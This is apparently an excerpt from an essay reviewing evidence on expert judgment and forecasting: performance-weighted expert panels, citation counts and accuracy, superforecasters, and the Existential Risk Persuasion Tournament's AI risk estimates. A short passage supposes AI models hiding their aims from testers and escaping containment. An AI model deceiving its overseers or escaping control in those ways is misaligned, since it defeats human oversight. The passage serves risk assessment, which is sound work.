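In all six workshops, the average participant became much more accurate after the discussion. In five of them, the average of the group's second answers was about as accurate as the highest-status person's first answers, or better, and in the sixth that person did slightly better. This comparison favours the group, because the highest-status person's first answers came before the discussion. But a government choosing between one eminent adviser and a structured panel faces roughly the same comparison, and a panel doesn't require it to guess correctly who is best.

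A later study of ecologists, *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* by Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, reached a similar result on credentials. It used the answers of 58 experts to 13 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much bleached coral the next survey would find at a particular reef. Some individuals beat the average of their group, but the organisers could not have picked them in advance from their credentials or demographic data.

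### Whether performance weights work on new questions

If reputation and citations are weak guides, an alternative is to test experts on questions with known answers and give the most weight to those who do well. Supporters of the classical model, which does this, have the most data on the approach, but researchers have argued since 2008 about how much the data prove.

As with the nuclear panels, an analyst who sets experts' weights using ten questions and then scores the result on the same ten will nearly always find that weighting helped. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reviewed 33 studies that public bodies and other clients had commissioned between 2006 and 2015. When scored this way, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them.

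Ideally, researchers would test the weights on the questions the organisers wanted answered, but the organisers rarely learn those answers. Researchers instead use some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them, which is called an out-of-sample test.

| How researchers divided the seed questions | Comparisons | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Left out one question at a time | 14 studies | 9 |
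| Set weights on one half, scored on the other | 26, from 13 panels | 20 |
| Tried every possible division | 62 studies | 45 |
| Set weights on 80%, scored on 20% | 33 studies | 26 |
| The same, with newer studies added | 49 studies | 42 |

Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, ran the test in the top row. Chance could easily produce his result of nine wins out of 14. Lin and Cheng left out one question at a time in larger sets of studies. They found a significant advantage for performance weights across a set of 28 studies, but not when they extended the set to 40.

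Cooke made a good argument that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the expert who favours heads has given the remaining nine tosses four times the probability the other expert did. That expert's weight rises to 0.8, and the combined chance of heads rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. But this forecast is tested on the missing tail, to which it gives only 32%. The same happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head. Each removal shifts the weights towards whoever was wrong about the removed question, so the test makes the method look worse than it is.

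Colson and Cooke's test, in the fourth row, avoids most of this bias by leaving out 20% of the questions and averaging over every possible choice of which to leave out. If the two kinds of weighting were equally good, performance weights would have only about a one in a thousand chance of winning 26 or more times out of 33. Performance weights typically had 3.4 times the combined score of equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on new questions.

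The remaining advantage of performance weights comes from their information scores, which were about twice as high as those of equal weights on new questions. Their calibration scores were worse, at about 75% of the equal-weight level. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi found the same pattern in the 49 studies of the last row, with average calibration scores of 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. They consider this a good trade-off, because a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5 and the performance-weighted ranges were much narrower. That is probably right for an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but for someone judging a possible catastrophe, too narrow a range could hide the worst outcome, so the less precise but better calibrated answer might be safer.

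There are other reasons for caution. Using 80% of the questions to set the weights favours performance weights somewhat. When Colson and Cooke used only 20% to 40%, performance weights won just 19 or 20 of the 33 studies. Weights based on two or three questions are mostly luck, so there is a good reason to use more, but using 80% of ten seed questions leaves only two for scoring. In four of the 33 studies, performance weights did worse than equal weights on average, no matter how many questions Colson and Cooke used to set them. Cooke also co-wrote most of the favourable tests, although the code for the largest ones came from another team, led by Justin Eggstaff.

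*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2018) summarises a more basic objection to performance weighting. Critics argue that lasting differences between experts are too hard to measure, so a good score on ten questions may be mostly luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested this using 49 studies. For each study, they created imaginary experts by randomly shuffling the real experts' answers among them, and repeated this a thousand times. If the differences between real experts were only luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. For example, a real panel's average calibration score should land in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

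This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty, at least within one set of questions from one field. It doesn't show that performance weights are the best way to use that difference. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi estimate that in about a fifth of the studies the experts may not have differed in any lasting way, so performance weights would have had no lasting difference to use. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did only slightly better than equal weights when a panel had no well-calibrated expert, and had a larger advantage when it had at least one.

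Hemming and colleagues, who did not develop the classical model, got mixed results in their reef study. They divided the 58 experts into eight groups and compared ways of combining the answers. The typical calibration score was 0.36 with equal weights and no higher with performance weights. The best versions of performance weights raised the typical information score from 1.14 to between 1.5 and 1.7, but some groups' best estimates became less accurate than an average member's. The study scored the weights on the same 13 questions used to set them. This should have helped performance weights, so the modest gain is a reason not to expect a large one elsewhere. Hemming and colleagues think testing is worthwhile mainly because it shows which combination to trust, even if that is the equally weighted one.

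The dispute is therefore about whether weighting experts by their test performance is much better than weighting them equally. Neither side proposes to weight experts by fame. Hanea and colleagues advise against weighting by self-ratings, colleagues' ratings or citation indices, and they consider performance the only sound basis for unequal weights. Testing also meets less resistance than one might expect, since only one of the 124 people who attended Burgman's workshops refused to let the organisers use their estimates.

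Performance weighting assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real ones. Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how safe this assumption is. The best are predictions about the same subject as the real questions, and the last resort is past facts from a neighbouring subject. They also mention two studies in which experts who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another. For AI catastrophe, any seed question has to come from a neighbouring subject, because nobody will have a settled answer to the main question in time to use it. The chance of a catastrophe also depends heavily on whether several safeguards would fail together, which is closer to the second kind of estimate, where those experts did worse.

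## Experts' forecasts of experiments and world events

Seed questions mostly test what experts know about their field, but a judge of AI risk has to predict what will happen. Researchers have also asked experts to forecast the results of unfinished experiments and political events, then scored the forecasts once the outcomes were known. Several of these studies recorded how eminent each expert was.

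### Citations and accuracy in an online experiment

The economists DellaVigna and Pope (2017) tested citation counts most directly, in *Predicting Experimental Results*. Nearly 10,000 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. DellaVigna and Pope divided them into 18 groups and gave each group a different paragraph of instructions. For example, some workers could earn a bonus for every 100 points, while others earned money for a charity.

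Before anyone had seen the full results, 208 academics forecast the average scores of 15 of the groups, using the results of the other three as a guide. They were economists and psychologists, and most were interested in how people respond to incentives. DellaVigna and Pope would pick five of them at random and pay each up to $1,000, depending on the accuracy of their forecasts.

When DellaVigna and Pope split the academics into three groups by Google Scholar citations, the least cited group made the most accurate forecasts. Full professors were, if anything, worse than assistant professors. Rushing does not explain these results, because eminent academics took as long over the survey as everyone else, and adjusting for effort did not change the estimates. Academics who had published on the subject of a particular treatment did no better on that treatment, and the data rule out an improvement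 of even 9 points, about 5% of a typical error.

In the 2016 version of the paper, DellaVigna and Pope wrote that more citations went with lower accuracy. A year later they wrote only that citations did not improve it. The weaker claim is safer, and it still means that picking the most cited of these academics would not have improved accuracy. The academics themselves expected the 15 most cited people in the group to do better than the rest, but those 15 did worse. They also wrongly expected PhD students to be less accurate.

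Asking more people improved accuracy far more than asking eminent people. The average of all 208 forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individuals. On a typical treatment, 37% of the academics beat the average, but they were different people each time, while the average did reasonably well on all the treatments.

A simple model explains how quickly this benefit arrives. Each forecast contains an error that everyone shares, perhaps because they have read the same papers, and an error particular to the forecaster. Averaging cancels the particular errors but leaves the shared one. If the particular errors are independent of one another, then for N forecasters

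error of the average = √(shared error² + particular error² / N)

DellaVigna and Pope report an error of 169 points for a single academic and 93 for all 208 as a group. These figures imply a shared error of about 92 points and an individual error of about 141. The formula can then predict the errors for groups of sizes in between.

| Academics averaged | Reported error (points) | Error from the formula |
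|---|---|---|
| 1 | 169 | (used to fit) |
| 5 | 114 | 112 |
| 20 | 99 | 98 |
| 208 | 93 | (used to fit) |

Five academics forecast much better than one, and twenty did nearly as well as 208. Adding more academics could not have reduced the error below 92, because they shared that much of it. The shared error may be much larger for AI catastrophe, because no outcome has yet corrected AI researchers' common assumptions. A big panel could therefore agree closely and still be far off.

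DellaVigna and Pope checked whether accuracy on one treatment predicted accuracy on the others. The treatment they used paid 4 cents per 100 points, and forecasters could roughly work out its score from the examples. Forecasters whose error on it was 100 points smaller also had smaller errors on the other treatments, by about 10 points among academics, 24 among students and 31 among online workers. A single past forecast was therefore informative, but mostly about non-experts. Selecting students on that forecast, the time they took and their confidence made a large difference. The average forecast of twenty students from the best fifth was off by 76 points, compared with 101 for twenty academics. The same procedure did not find a better subgroup among the academics, probably because few of them were very inaccurate.

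The academics were more accurate than the public. A typical online worker's forecast was off by 272 points, compared with 175 for an academic's. But the workers erred mostly by guessing too low for every group. They ranked the treatments as well as the academics did, and the ranking from their average forecast was better (a correlation of 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.83). Ranking dangers may therefore require different judges than estimating how great each one is.

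DellaVigna and Pope give three reasons why their results might not apply elsewhere. First, the task was artificial, and experts might do better where there are more earlier studies. Second, experts might do better in settings with more economic or institutional detail, such as health insurance. Third, the academics spent only minutes on forecasts that a real adviser might consider for weeks. The second and third reasons apply to AI catastrophe, but the first may not, since there are no past AI catastrophes to study. The study is still strong evidence against assuming that citations help, because these academics had good reason to expect that citations would.

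### Eminence and closeness to the subject in other fields

In cancer research, a higher h-index was associated with better forecasts. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees about six attempts to repeat well-known experiments on mice. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would reach statistical significance and a 50% chance that its effect would be as large as the original. Five attempts had results by the time of the study, and none reached statistical significance or produced an effect as large as the original.

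The researchers' average Brier score was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Those with a higher h-index scored better (a correlation of −0.15 between h-index and Brier score). Scores were worse on studies close to a researcher's own work, averaging 0.44 compared with 0.38 on the others. More confident researchers also did worse.

Both results have the same weakness, because none of the five experiments replicated. When every outcome counts as 0, the Brier score is the square of the stated probability, so a researcher who knew nothing and said 10% every time would have scored 0.01. The study can show that researchers with a high h-index were more sceptical, but not that they could tell a sound experiment from an unsound one. If all five had replicated, the same people would have looked like the worst judges. The correlation is also small, accounting for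 about 2% of the differences in scores. Benjamin and colleagues ask for a test on a larger set of experiments before anyone draws conclusions about skill.

Being close to a project seems to make people optimistic about it. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked the lead investigators of 740 trials for forecasts about their own studies. The forecasts were too high on all three questions that the team scored, even though lead investigators should know their own trials best.

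| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment beats the comparison on the main outcome | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| The trial recruits as many patients as planned | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| The trial finishes data collection on time | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |

Forecasting 50% every time would have done as well as the investigators on the main outcome and far better on the other two. A rule based only on how often past trials finished on time would have scored 0.14 on the last question. The investigators' forecasts were badly calibrated, but they distinguished fairly well between trials that succeeded and trials that failed. On the main outcome, a randomly chosen successful trial had about a 76% chance of having a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues did not report whether the h-index predicted accuracy,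 and only 17% of those they invited replied. The finding is still a reason for caution about asking AI developers for the chance that their own safety measures will work.

Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin (2023) reviewed five such studies in *Predicting clinical trial results*. They concluded that individual experts' forecasts were often uninformative, while pooled forecasts often gave some indication of which trials would succeed. This agrees with the averaging result from the key-pressing experiment.

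Social scientists have tried to forecast trends in society, which is closer to what a judge of AI risk has to do. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, gave 86 teams three years of data on 12 measures of American life, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In May 2020 the teams forecast each measure month by month for a year. They were more accurate than the average forecast of 802 members of the public on four measures and no better on the other eight. They beat all three simple statistical rules, such as extending a straight line, on only one measure. In a second round six months later, 120 teams who had data from the start of the pandemic beat the rules on five.

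Across the rounds, teams forecast more accurately if a member had published on the subject or had taken part in forecasting competitions before. Each kind of experience accounted for only about 1% of the differences in accuracy, and a team's confidence accounted for none. The pandemic may have made the year unusually hard for anyone relying on past research.

The best evidence for close expertise comes from research funding. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, studied more than 16,000 reviews of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of medical research. They used a language model to measure how similar each proposal was to the reviewer's publications, and followed the funded projects for at least five years.

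Scores from the reviewers closest to a proposal's subject predicted the project's results. Projects they scored one step lower on a five-step scale went on to have about 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. Other reviewers' scores did not reliably predict results. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* seemed to have more influence over what got funded, but their scores were no more predictive than other people's. A famous committee member could likewise have more influence without having better judgment.

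Close reviewers were more accurate than others when they disliked a proposal but less accurate when they loved it, so they tended to overrate work in their own area. Li (2017) found something similar at the US National Institutes of Health, where reviewers were both better informed and more biased about their own field, and the benefit of their knowledge at least matched the harm from their bias.

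The Danish comparison has two limits. First, the foundation chose which reviewer saw which proposal, so close reviewers may have received the proposals that were easier to judge. A later trial, registered as *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, assigns proposals to reviewers at random to avoid this problem. Second, the outcomes in the Danish data were mainly publications and citations, which measure a project's success among researchers, not whether its findings were right.

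This evidence suggests choosing judges who have studied the particular AI risk over people who are famous for something else, but discounting the specialists' enthusiasm. A safety researcher may overrate the importance of the danger they study, and an engineer may overrate the reliability of the safeguards they build.

### Political experts and media prominence

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the largest study of expert forecasts about world events. From the 1980s until the early 2000s, he collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). For a typical question, the experts gave a probability to each of three possible futures, for example that a country's economic growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same.

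On average, experts' forecasts were little better than giving each possible outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts forecasting in their own field barely beat experts from other fields. Neither a doctorate nor years of experience made much difference.

Experts who were more prominent in the media tended to make slightly less accurate forecasts, mainly because they were overconfident. Tetlock explained this by differences in how people think. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he called people who explain most events with one big idea "hedgehogs" and people who combine many small ideas "foxes". Foxes were clearly the better forecasters, and whether an expert was a fox or a hedgehog predicted accuracy better than any credential did. Hedgehogs make better television guests because they tell a simple story without qualifications.

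A person who picks experts from news coverage gets more hedgehogs, Tetlock's term for experts who rely on one big idea, than a person who picks at random. This is true whether fame makes people overconfident or journalists seek out the overconfident. But the link between fame and overconfidence was modest, and Tetlock measured media prominence, not citations. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun became prominent because of their research, whereas many of Tetlock's experts were prominent because they were good at commentary. His result is evidence about whether well-known experts are reliable, but it would be a stretch to apply it to citation counts.

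The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock made experts look worse than they are by mostly asking questions on which they disagree. Experts would do very well on a question such as whether a rich democracy will still hold elections next year. Tetlock's data give this objection some support, since a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. The objection has less force for AI catastrophe, because experts do disagree about it.

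Forecast length is another problem. Experts did better than chance on events about a year away, but their advantage faded over three to five years. Tetlock later complained that people had reduced his book to the joke that experts are no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, when it had also identified a group who did better. The participants were also anonymous and had little to lose by answering carelessly. A scientist who testifies to a government might take more trouble, though few scientists who speak publicly about AI risk have had their forecasts scored.

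### How the Good Judgment Project found superforecasters

In his next study, Tetlock looked for people who were good at forecasting. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a four-year tournament in which university teams forecast events such as elections, treaties and conflicts. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and used the Brier score to measure each one's accuracy. At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams.

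The top 2% of forecasters from the first year became more accurate in the second, after joining the teams. If their first-year scores had been mostly luck, they would have fallen back to average. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that a forecaster's results in one year correlated at about 0.65 with the next year's, and that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept the title from one year to the next.

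Those two figures suggest that skill alone does not explain the superforecasters' repeated success. On a bell curve, the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.65 between years, they should average about 1.6 the following year, still better than 94% of forecasters. Only about a quarter of them should be in the top 2% again, but the actual share was far higher. The elite teams probably account for much of the difference, since superforecasters could share information and push one another to update their forecasts, while ordinary volunteers carried on as before.

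Even 1.6 standard deviations is a far larger expected advantage than any credential in this literature gives. But that advantage applies to new questions like those used to select the forecasters, which were mostly about politics and mostly settled within a year.

### Top forecasters compared with domain experts

Many people drew the bolder conclusion from the project that skilled amateurs beat professionals. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb looked for evidence of this. They were 99% confident that top forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that top forecasters beat simple models. They found few studies comparing top forecasters with experts, and the best one found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. In the only study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts,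 which was unpublished, the forecasters were ahead by about 3%.

The best-known claim is that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. It became public after someone leaked results to the newspaper columnist David Ignatius. Leech and Yagudin at first repeated part of it, then corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that the comparison had not isolated superforecasters. The winning entry was a formula that combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. The analysts' entry was a prediction market, where people trade on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. A market made up of the project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse.

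The formula gave more weight to people with better records, and then "extremised" the result by pushing it towards 0% or 100%. The reasoning is that several people who each lean the same way for different reasons have more evidence between them than any one of them has. One common version is

new probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the group's probability and a is a number above 1 that analysts set from past questions. With a = 2, a group forecast of 70% becomes 84%.

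The step works when people's reasons really differ and the past questions resemble the new one. Using it for AI catastrophe would be reckless, because the same formula turns a 5% chance into 0.3%. Arithmetic alone would make a danger that worries many experts look negligible.

It is also unclear how expert the analysts were on the questions they answered. One commenter on the review noted that a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The commenter saw forecasting platforms mainly as a way to find good experts more reliably than by the usual signals, such as a PhD, which is probably the best use of this evidence. Another commenter, from the company that now employs the superforecasters, argued for combining both groups.

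Leech and Yagudin suspected that knowledge matters more for forecasting machine learning than for forecasting politics, because predicting what systems will do requires understanding how they improve with scale. They suggested recruiting machine learning researchers who enjoy forecasting and selecting among them by results. After about two weeks of work on the review, they gave this only a 40% chance of being right. Their suspicion fits the funding study, in which knowledge of the subject mattered and prestige did not.

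### When experience improves judgment

In some professions experienced people judge very well, while in others they do no better than beginners. The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions in a 1992 article and found that the difference depended largely on the kind of work. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges tend to be good, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists tend to be poor. People in the first group face similar problems repeatedly, can break a problem into parts, and find out how accurate their judgments were. They also mostly judge things, whereas the second group mostly judges human behaviour.

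Daniel Kahneman, who studied the mistakes people make, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of fire commanders, largely agreed in a joint 2009 article subtitled *A Failure to Disagree*. They concluded that people can trust an expert's intuition only when the environment contains regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman contrasted anaesthetists, who see at once when a patient reacts badly, with radiologists, who seldom learn whether a diagnosis was right. An expert can also have good intuition for one part of a job and not for another, without noticing the difference.

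Benjamin and colleagues add that experts have to state their judgments as numbers, and that forecasts may improve when experts are accountable to a sceptical audience.

A little feedback did not clearly improve cancer specialists' forecasts of clinical trials. Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, randomly chose some of 148 specialists to practise on five finished trials and see how accurate they had been. On new trials, their average Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.22 for specialists without the practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups beat the 0.25 they would have scored by always guessing 50%, so specialists can know something useful about trials in their field. Five examples are far fewer than the thousands of days on which a weather forecaster learns whether it rained.

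The table applies these conditions to three judgments that a leading AI scientist might make. The entries are rough, but the differences between rows are large.

| Judgment | When the answer comes | Chances to learn | Do past patterns hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a new way of training a network will work | Hours to weeks | Hundreds over a career | Often |
| Whether AI agents will cause a certain kind of security incident next year | Within a year | A few dozen so far | Partly, since the systems keep changing |
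| Whether AI will cause human extinction | Too late to be of use | None | Nobody knows |

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have all had superb practice at the judgment in the top row. Their intuition there deserves great respect, and they developed methods that most of their colleagues had dismissed. But their feeling of insight persists when the question changes to extinction, which is the problem Kahneman and Klein warned about. The answer in the bottom row also depends on human behaviour, which Shanteau found experts judge poorly.

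Superforecasters also fail the test in the bottom row, because their feedback comes from questions that resolve within about a year. Their practice may teach them to start from how often similar events have happened and to change their minds in small steps. Those habits help most when there are similar events to count.

Nuclear safety analysts face a milder version of this problem, because reactor meltdowns are rare. They estimate how often each pump and valve fails and work out which combinations of failures would be disastrous. Experts could take a similar approach to AI by forecasting separately whether models hide their aims from testers, whether they can break out of the systems that contain them, and whether the people in charge notice in time and can stop them. Experts can build a track record on each of these questions, because tests and incidents keep providing results to check forecasts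 against. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how the steps combine and whether a failure that people have so far contained could become one that they can't. For example, a system that can deceive its testers may also be the one best able to escape.

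## Forecasts of AI progress and AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of human extinction and also forecast smaller events whose outcomes would soon be known. The Institute wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether accurate short-run forecasters hold any particular view of long-run danger. The second question matters to anyone hoping to choose judges of AI risk by track record.

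### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament had 169 participants, who were superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or extinction in general. The Forecasting Research Institute reported 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in an early account, but 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on social media in September 2025. One of these must be a mistake, but it hardly matters here because the results are medians for each group.

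Participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and revised both in teams over four stages. The Institute paid for accurate short-run forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay for it, so on distant questions the Institute rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

A "catastrophe" meant an event killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The totals below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

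| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI was 2.13%, and the AI experts' was several times higher. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. Yet when the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing such risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The choice between the groups would therefore matter more to someone who needed a probability than to someone deciding where the next grant should go.

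The sceptics argued that killing all but 5,000 people would mean reaching desert settlements, remote islands and isolated tribes, and that an AI would gain little from hunting them down. They also pointed out that people had been predicting human-level AI for decades. The more worried participants cited the speed of recent progress, the incentive to put efficient systems in charge of important things, and weapons such as engineered viruses.

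Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, the Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

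In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They think people may have been looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because they would never face an embarrassing score on a question about 2100. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

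Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes more mundane explanations from Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also thought the organisers should have focused people's attention on fewer questions, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability. In the workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, discussion did make people more accurate, but someone in the room might have known the answers to those questions.

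The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that philanthropic movement. One reader of the Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. So the 3% may be higher than AI experts in general would have given. But the surveys of conference authors found a median of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes, which suggests that the sample was not wildly unrepresentative.

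Estimates of very small probabilities may also depend on how the organisers ask for them. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events. An Institute employee thought the tournament's participants would be less suggestible, since most experts already had an opinion and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but the Institute had not tested it on them.

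### Scoring the first 38 questions

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests: school competition mathematics (MATH), knowledge of many academic subjects (MMLU), understanding of long texts (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

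| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as an event that happened, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by saying 50% every time. The experts' better score is the clearest evidence so far that knowing the subject helps more than a general forecasting record when predicting AI progress.

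The same experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, and they were more accurate only on AI, where change was fast. Their advantage on AI could therefore reflect general optimism about technology as much as an understanding of neural networks, and four test results are too few to tell which.

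Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile.

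Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. The questions suited these rules, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the groups. The median may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Extending the current trend would therefore have been a good starting point for forecasting AI's next few test scores.

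### Why short-run accuracy did not settle the dispute about extinction

The Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower risk estimates than the least accurate quarter.

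If a government had chosen the most accurate quarter of this tournament's participants as its advisers and asked them about extinction, it would have received roughly the same spread of answers as from the whole group. Their track records would have given it no reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%.

A track record may still be useful in ways that this comparison could miss, because scores on 38 questions are partly luck, which weakens the observed correlation. If true skill correlated 0.3 with long-run views and half the variation in scores were luck, the observed correlation would be about 0.3 × √0.5, or 0.21. With 169 people, chance alone produces correlations up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the study would probably have detected a link of that strength but missed a true correlation of 0.1.

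But even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate forecasters believe about 2100. To conclude that those beliefs are right, we would have to assume that skill at forecasting two years ahead carries over to forecasting eighty years ahead. Tetlock's earlier research gives a reason to doubt this, since experts' advantage over chance faded within three to five years.

Settled questions can also favour one side of a dispute without measuring anyone's general skill, as long as the two sides had predicted different things. By Bayes' rule,

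odds after the event = odds before × (probability one side gave it ÷ probability the other side gave it)

If both sides gave an event a 20% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the outcome doesn't help us tell which side is right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The answers to most short-run questions could therefore provide little evidence about whether the worried or the unworried were right.

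The results on the AI tests favored the experts over the superforecasters. All four results followed from the same unexpected improvement in language models, so they should be counted as a single surprise. Using the average probabilities, this gives a ratio of about 2.5, enough to move someone from 50% to about 72% confidence in the experts' view. Multiplying the four ratios in the table gives about 65, but that treats the results as independent. The results support the view that AI progresses quickly. They are weaker evidence on whether fast AI is deadly, and the experts and superforecasters still differed sixfold on the probability of extinction when they assumed the same technology.

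More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, which will show whether people who forecast well over two years also do so over eight. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the experts' forecasts of the speed of progress would again be closer, but no settled question will test anyone's estimate of extinction itself. A track record can therefore help a government choose judges of near-term AI developments, but for extinction risk it is useful mainly for excluding people who handle probabilities badly.

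### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Institute began a larger project in which citations help decide who takes part. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a monthly survey, known as LEAP, that will run for at least three years. They aimed to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. The first three waves included 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

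The organisers invited the most cited AI authors in several age groups, along with authors of highly rated conference papers, staff at AI companies and people on *TIME* magazine's list of the most influential people in AI. Participants could recommend others, who had to meet the criteria for one of the other groups or have more than 1,000 citations (300 for students and recent PhDs). This threshold excluded only seven of the recommended people who enrolled.

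| Experts in the first three waves | Number | Median citations | Share with citation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 7,100 | 95% |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 9,100 | 59% |
| Economists | 68 | 2,200 | 96% |

Ten of the computer scientists were among the 200 most cited authors in AI. Highly cited people seem to have been about as willing to join as others, unlike in the earlier surveys of conference authors. The invited computer scientists on the top-cited list averaged 148,000 citations, and those who accepted averaged 120,000. People with ties to effective altruism were overrepresented, making up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Giving their answers less weight did not meaningfully change the results.

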